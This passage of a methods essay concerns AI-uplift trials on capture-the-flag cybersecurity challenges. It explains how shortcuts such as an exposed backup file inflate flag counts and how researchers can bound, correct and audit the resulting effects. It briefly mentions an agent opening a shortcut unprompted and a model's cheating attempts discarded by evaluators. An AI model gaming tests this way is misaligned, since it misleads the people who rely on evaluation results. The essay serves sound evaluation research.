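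People can delegate more of the work when they use agents. Kearns and colleagues describe behaviour in the 2026 picoCTF that suggested participants were running systems they could not fully supervise or predict.

Refusals may push people towards shortcuts too. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI access had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. A chatbot that won't write injection text may still list the folders where websites often keep backups, because that sounds like routine administration. Nobody has tested whether refusals have this effect, but a trial could compare what participants did just before and just after a refusal.

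### When everyone follows the same agent

People who use the same agent may also take the same route into a network. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal networks in Yu and colleagues' experiment, 12 got in through the same application, GoFinance. Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. One person with AI directed the agent to attack the gateway, but the attack failed, and the agent then got in through GoFinance.

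Only three people in the control arm got inside, so their paths can't be compared closely with the AI arm's. Members of the AI arm shared a way in, but they did not converge on everything. As a group, they made 104 different findings, while the control arm made 62.

If people in the AI arm of the web-shop trial share an agent, its habits could affect the results more than their own. If the agent usually tries the login form first, almost nobody in that arm will use the backup, and AI may appear to reduce shortcuts. If it usually lists the public folders first, most of the arm may submit the backup's flag, and AI will appear to increase shortcuts. Neither result would show much about other challenges or agents. Sixty people following one agent provide less information about path choice than the same number working independently, so adding participants would help less than adding challenges.

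Participants can redirect an agent that is stuck. One participant with AI had spent time on an application called SeaCMS without gaining further access, then told the agent to return to GoFinance, which led into the internal networks. When the agent worked alone, it kept exploring SeaCMS and never reached those networks. Yu and colleagues found that the agent switched to a different attack path after 31% of interventions. This is one reason an agent's solo runs can be a poor guide to what happens in a study's AI arm. Good steering may get the agent out of a dead end before it looks for a shortcut, but repeated requests for the flag may make it look sooner.

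### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers could measure the difference directly by leaving the backup in the web shop for both arms and giving it its own flag, recorded separately. This would work equally well in both arms because it would not depend on AI logs or screen recordings.

Researchers could also test whether people use the backup mainly because they get stuck on the injection. They would build one version of the shop with an easy injection and another with a hard one, keep the same backup in the same folder, and randomly assign the versions within each arm. If getting stuck is the main reason, AI should reduce use of the backup most in the version where it helps most with the injection. If the agent just opens whatever it finds first, the difficulty of the injection should have little effect on how often the backup is used.

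The planted backup should go in extra challenges, separate from those that measure uplift, because some people will stop trying once they have a flag. Several such challenges with different shortcuts would be better than one, because people converge strongly on the path an agent usually takes. The researchers would still need the AI conversations, because the server could not show whether a participant had asked for the backup or the agent had opened it unprompted.

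## Correcting and reporting the effect of AI access

If participants in the AI arm get more flags from the web shop's backup than those in the control arm, the estimated effect of AI access includes the difference. Researchers who know how participants obtained each flag can calculate exactly how much this adds to the estimate.

Everyone in a trial either captures the flag by a path that meets the written rule, captures it by another path, or never captures it. Assume for simplicity that every flag that fails the rule came from a shortcut. Then in each arm, as a share of all the people in it,

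raw flag rate = path-verified rate + shortcut rate.

Subtracting the control arm's rates from the AI arm's gives

raw effect = path-verified effect + difference in shortcut rates.

The raw effect of AI access is too large if the AI arm has more shortcuts and too small if the control arm has more. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds in any trial.

Shortcuts that both arms take equally often cancel out of the difference between their success rates, but not out of the ratio. Suppose 20% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm perform the injection, so AI access doubles the rate. If another 10% of each arm opens the backup, the raw rates are 30% and 20%. The difference is still ten points, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.5. In Hack The Box's 2025 competition, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Shortcuts could have distorted that ratio even if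 both groups took them equally often.

### An invented trial with 80 people in each arm

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the 80 people in each arm, 32 in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm capture the web shop's flag:

32/80 − 20/80 = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points.

The 95% interval allows for chance differences between the people in the two arms. Its margin is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/80 + 0.25 × 0.75/80) ≈ 14 points,

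so the interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. Researchers who only counted flags would report a statistically significant uplift.

Reviewers then find that 10 of the AI arm's flags and 2 of the control arm's came from the backup. That leaves 22 people in the AI arm (27.5%) and 18 in the control arm (22.5%) who performed the injection. The path-verified effect is 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18. The other 10 points of the raw effect are the difference in shortcut rates (12.5% − 2.5%).

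AI access may still help with injection, since the new interval includes the original 15 points, but the trial is too small to tell. Detecting a true effect of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 1,200 people in each arm. There is better evidence that AI access made people more likely to use the backup, because the interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 18 points.

### What the shortcut-takers might have done

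The path-verified count scores the 12 people who used the backup as failures. This is correct for measuring how many people performed the injection while the backup was available, but using it to measure how many could have performed it assumes that none of the 12 could. Some of them may have opened the backup in the first ten minutes and never tried the login form. In the 2014 picoCTF, teams that submitted a shared flag went on to solve their own version of the challenge in 68% of cases.

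Suppose that without the backup, the same share *q* of the shortcut-takers in each arm would have performed the injection. The effect is then 5 + 10*q* points, which ranges from the path-verified effect of 5 points when *q* = 0 to the raw effect of 15 points when *q* = 1. The picoCTF figure would give 11.8 points, but there is little reason to think it applies here, because those teams were school students who had days to return to a challenge.

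The share could also differ between the arms. AI access might lead capable people to the backup before they try anything else, while in the control arm only people who are stuck look for it. Without evidence on this, researchers can still bound the effect using the extreme cases. The effect is smallest if, without the backup, all ten shortcut-takers in the AI arm would have failed and both in the control arm would have succeeded. It is largest in the reverse case.

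| Treatment of shortcut-takers | AI arm | Control arm | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed (raw count) | 32/80 | 20/80 | 15 |
| All fail (path-verified count) | 22/80 | 18/80 | 5 |
| Fail in the AI arm, succeed in the control arm | 22/80 | 20/80 | 2.5 |
| Succeed in the AI arm, fail in the control arm | 32/80 | 18/80 | 17.5 |

The bounds of 2.5 and 17.5 points account for any way the shortcut-takers might have performed without the shortcuts, but not for chance. Adding the usual margins of error widens the range to between −11 and 32 points. The distance between the bounds is always the sum of the two groups' shortcut rates, here 12.5 + 2.5 = 15 points, so closing shortcuts before the trial makes the estimate more precise and less biased.

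Letting people continue after they submit a flag, as the sample rule does, also helps narrow the bounds. Suppose that four of the ten shortcut-takers in the AI arm and one of the two in the control arm kept trying until their time ran out but never found the intended solution. We can fairly safely count those five as failures, although some may have lost interest after getting a flag. Only the people who stopped are then in doubt, and the bounds become 3.75 and 12.5 points.

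For AI models working alone, how evaluators treat shortcuts can matter far more. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### Dropping people and dropping tasks

Excluding the 12 shortcut-takers assumes that they would have succeeded as often as everyone else in their arm, though nobody knows what they could have done. The AI arm would then have 22 successes among 70 people and the control arm 18 among 78, an effect of about 8 percentage points.

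Dropping participants who took the shortcut also undoes the randomisation, because AI access may have affected who took it. Suppose AI access has no effect on injection, and 20 of the 80 people in each arm perform it. In the AI arm, a chatbot also leads 20 weaker participants to the backup. If the researchers drop them, the AI arm's success rate becomes 20/60, or 33%, against 25% in the control arm, and they report a false uplift of 8 points. If the chatbot instead leads ten of the people who would have performed the injection to the backup, dropping them leaves 10/70, or 14%, and AI access appears to reduce success.

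*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) warns that social scientists often distort their results by removing participants or adjusting for characteristics that the treatment could have changed. The standard safeguard in medical research is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all participants according to the group they were randomly assigned to. According to *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002), most clinical researchers and statisticians agree that a trial's main analysis should use this method.

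Some exclusions are safe. *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial*, a statistical analysis plan, permits exclusions only for patients who should never have entered the trial. The evidence of ineligibility must have existed at randomisation, the patient must not have received the treatment, and two committee members who don't know the patient's group must agree. A participant who took a shortcut could not be excluded for it under these rules, because the shortcut happens after assignment.

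Even when an exclusion seems justified, researchers can report the result with and without it. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung-disease trial in which 11 of the 347 patients were ineligible but had been enrolled because of measurement errors. The investigators kept them in the main analysis and reported a second analysis without them, which led to the same conclusion. Rehman and colleagues recommend making such decisions before the analysis plan is final.

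Dropping a whole challenge from both arms, by contrast, keeps everyone in the comparison. If a trial has five challenges and one turns out to expose its flag, the researchers can still compare all 80 people in one arm with all 80 in the other on the remaining four. The defect was there before anyone received AI access, so removing the challenge doesn't select participants by how they responded to it.

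Even if the flawed challenge is excluded, it may have affected results on the others. If people in the AI arm read its flag in five minutes while people in the control arm spent an hour on it, the AI arm had more time for the rest. Separate time limits for each challenge prevent this. The estimate also covers four challenges instead of five, which matters if the excluded one was the only test of some skill.

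### Reviewers' mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the reviewers classified every flag correctly. Suppose instead that their labels are as reliable as the ones Milner and colleagues produced for AI agents, so that 93.5% of the flags labelled "verified" and 13.3% of those labelled "shortcut" are really valid. The corrected counts are

AI arm: 22 × 0.935 + 10 × 0.133 = 21.9

Control arm: 18 × 0.935 + 2 × 0.133 = 17.1

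and the effect is (21.9 − 17.1)/80, or about 6 points. The correction is small, but it is less certain than it looks. The 13.3% probably rests on only about 15 labels, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. That range alone would put the corrected effect between 5 and 8.5 points.

A larger problem is that these shares, called predictive values, can differ between the arms even when the reviewers are equally accurate in both. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of valid solves and reject 90% of shortcuts in each arm. If the AI arm has 22 valid solves and 10 shortcuts, they will reject an average of 1.1 valid solves and 9 shortcuts, so 11% of the rejected flags are valid. If the control arm has 18 valid solves and 2 shortcuts, they will reject an average of 0.9 valid solves and 1.8 shortcuts, so 33% of the rejected flags are valid. Using a single figure for both arms would be wrong. Lee,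 Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, find the same weakness in corrections that take predictive values from a set of cases with a different true success rate.

They prefer a formula that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of valid solves they accept) and specificity (the share of shortcuts they reject), which do not depend directly on how common shortcuts are. If *v* is the true share of an arm's flags that are valid, the share that reviewers accept is

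accepted share = sensitivity × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*).

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented trial, the reviewers accepted 22 of 32 flags in the AI arm and 18 of 20 in the control arm. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the formula gives 22.1 valid flags (69.1%) in the AI arm and 18.8 (94.1%) in the control arm. This lowers the effect from 5 points to about 4, whereas the earlier correction, which is also plausible, raised it to 6.

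The formula also needs good estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, and an uplift trial may have few shortcuts for estimating specificity. The control arm here has two. If the reviewers happened to accept both in a test, their estimated specificity would be zero, and the formula would turn 18 accepted flags out of 20 into 40 valid ones. Similarly, in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an evaluation of AI recommendation systems, one specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the reviewers do little better than chance. Even with a large dataset to correct, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled cases to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points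 for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

Even when a scorer is accurate overall, its accuracy in each arm still needs to be checked. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often AI models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists when users pressed them in different ways. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of a balanced sample. But on a set of matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference rater. The reference rater was also an AI model, so the smaller figure isn't certain either.

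Crayton explains the gap with an identity of the same form as the one for shortcuts. The error in the measured difference equals one group's net error minus the other's. In an uplift trial, an arm's net error is the number of shortcuts that reviewers wrongly accept minus the number of valid solves they wrongly reject, divided by the number of people in that arm. A raw flag count is the extreme case, equivalent to reviewers accepting everything.

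In medical simulations, a small difference in detection rates between groups was enough to bias the estimated effect. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* considers a test that detects 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people. The estimated odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of infection, was typically 9% too high. Swapping the two detection rates made it 4% too low.

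Crayton also applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to each prompt separately, using 48 checked responses for each. The formula reduced one difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Direct rating of the same cases gave 7.0. Crayton concludes that direct rating is better where it is feasible. The invented trial has only 52 flags, so its researchers should put their effort into a careful second review of every flag. They can then use the formula to show how much the result would change if the reviewers were less accurate than they seem.

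### Auditing a sample

A trial with many challenges may produce too many flags for people to review. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent cheating. If 5% of flags come from shortcuts, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none. A better method is to have AI reviewers label every flag, then have people check a random sample of the labels in each arm.

Suppose 80 people in each arm attempt ten challenges, for 800 attempts per arm. These numbers are also invented.

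| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | 400 | 300 |
| Flags the AI reviewers accept | 340 | 280 |
| Shortcuts that people find in a random 60 of those | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Estimated valid flags among all those accepted | 306 | 266 |
| Flags the AI reviewers reject, all of which people check | 60 | 20 |
| Valid flags that people find among those rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Estimated valid flags in total | 312 | 268 |

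The raw effect is 100/800, or 12.5 percentage points. The AI reviewers' labels alone give 7.5 points, and the audit lowers this to 44/800, or 5.5 points. People read 200 traces instead of 700. This method also uses predictive values, but it is sound because the researchers measured them separately in each arm, on a random sample of the trial's own flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines prediction-powered inference, a more general method that likewise combines automatic labels for every case with a smaller set that people have checked.

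Checking only 60 accepted flags per arm, instead of all of them, adds a margin of error of about 3.4 points to the estimate, on top of the usual chance differences between participants. Checking 120 per arm would reduce this margin to about 2.1 points.

People should also read the traces that look suspicious, but those traces can't replace the random sample. For one of Crayton's prompts, the reference rater confirmed 96% of the scorer's positive labels in a balanced sample but only 67% in a sample with many difficult cases.

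The interval has to account for participants who contribute several flags. A person who finds a shortcut on one challenge may look for the same shortcut on the next, so ten flags from one person are weaker evidence than ten from different people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by simulation. The researchers drew a new random set of papers from their data, randomly varied the classifier's estimated accuracy, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In an uplift trial, researchers would draw participants, rather than papers, within each arm and vary the audit results in the same way.

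### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies of this kind. They include registering the main outcome beforehand, scoring both arms by the same criteria, and reporting every exclusion with its reason. The guidelines also suggest requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI. The raw effect in the 80-person trial, before any check for shortcuts, has a p-value of about 0.04, so it would not meet that standard.

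For a trial that scores flags, the report should contain:

- The written rule for which solutions count, with the date on which the researchers fixed it and any later changes.
- The number of people in each arm, the raw flag count and the path-verified count, with intervals for both effects. Researchers should list shortcuts by type, because an exposed file and a copied answer have different remedies.
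- The bounds on the effect if the shortcut-takers could have solved the challenge properly.
- The number of flags in each arm whose path the reviewers could not establish, and the effect if all of these were valid in one arm and invalid in the other.
- The reviewers' rate of agreement in each arm, whether they could tell the arms apart, and the size and results of any audit.
- Every defect the researchers found in the challenges, when they found it and what they did about it.
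- The difference in shortcuts that would erase the effect.

Researchers without traces can still calculate how many extra shortcuts in the AI arm would change the result. In the 80-person trial, the raw effect disappears if the AI arm has 12 more shortcuts than the control arm. The effect would lose statistical significance if just one of the AI arm's 32 flags came from a shortcut and none of the control arm's did, because the interval would then include zero. In the RAND trial, the raw effect among novices would disappear with about seven extra shortcuts. A reader who knows the challenges can then judge whether that many are plausible.
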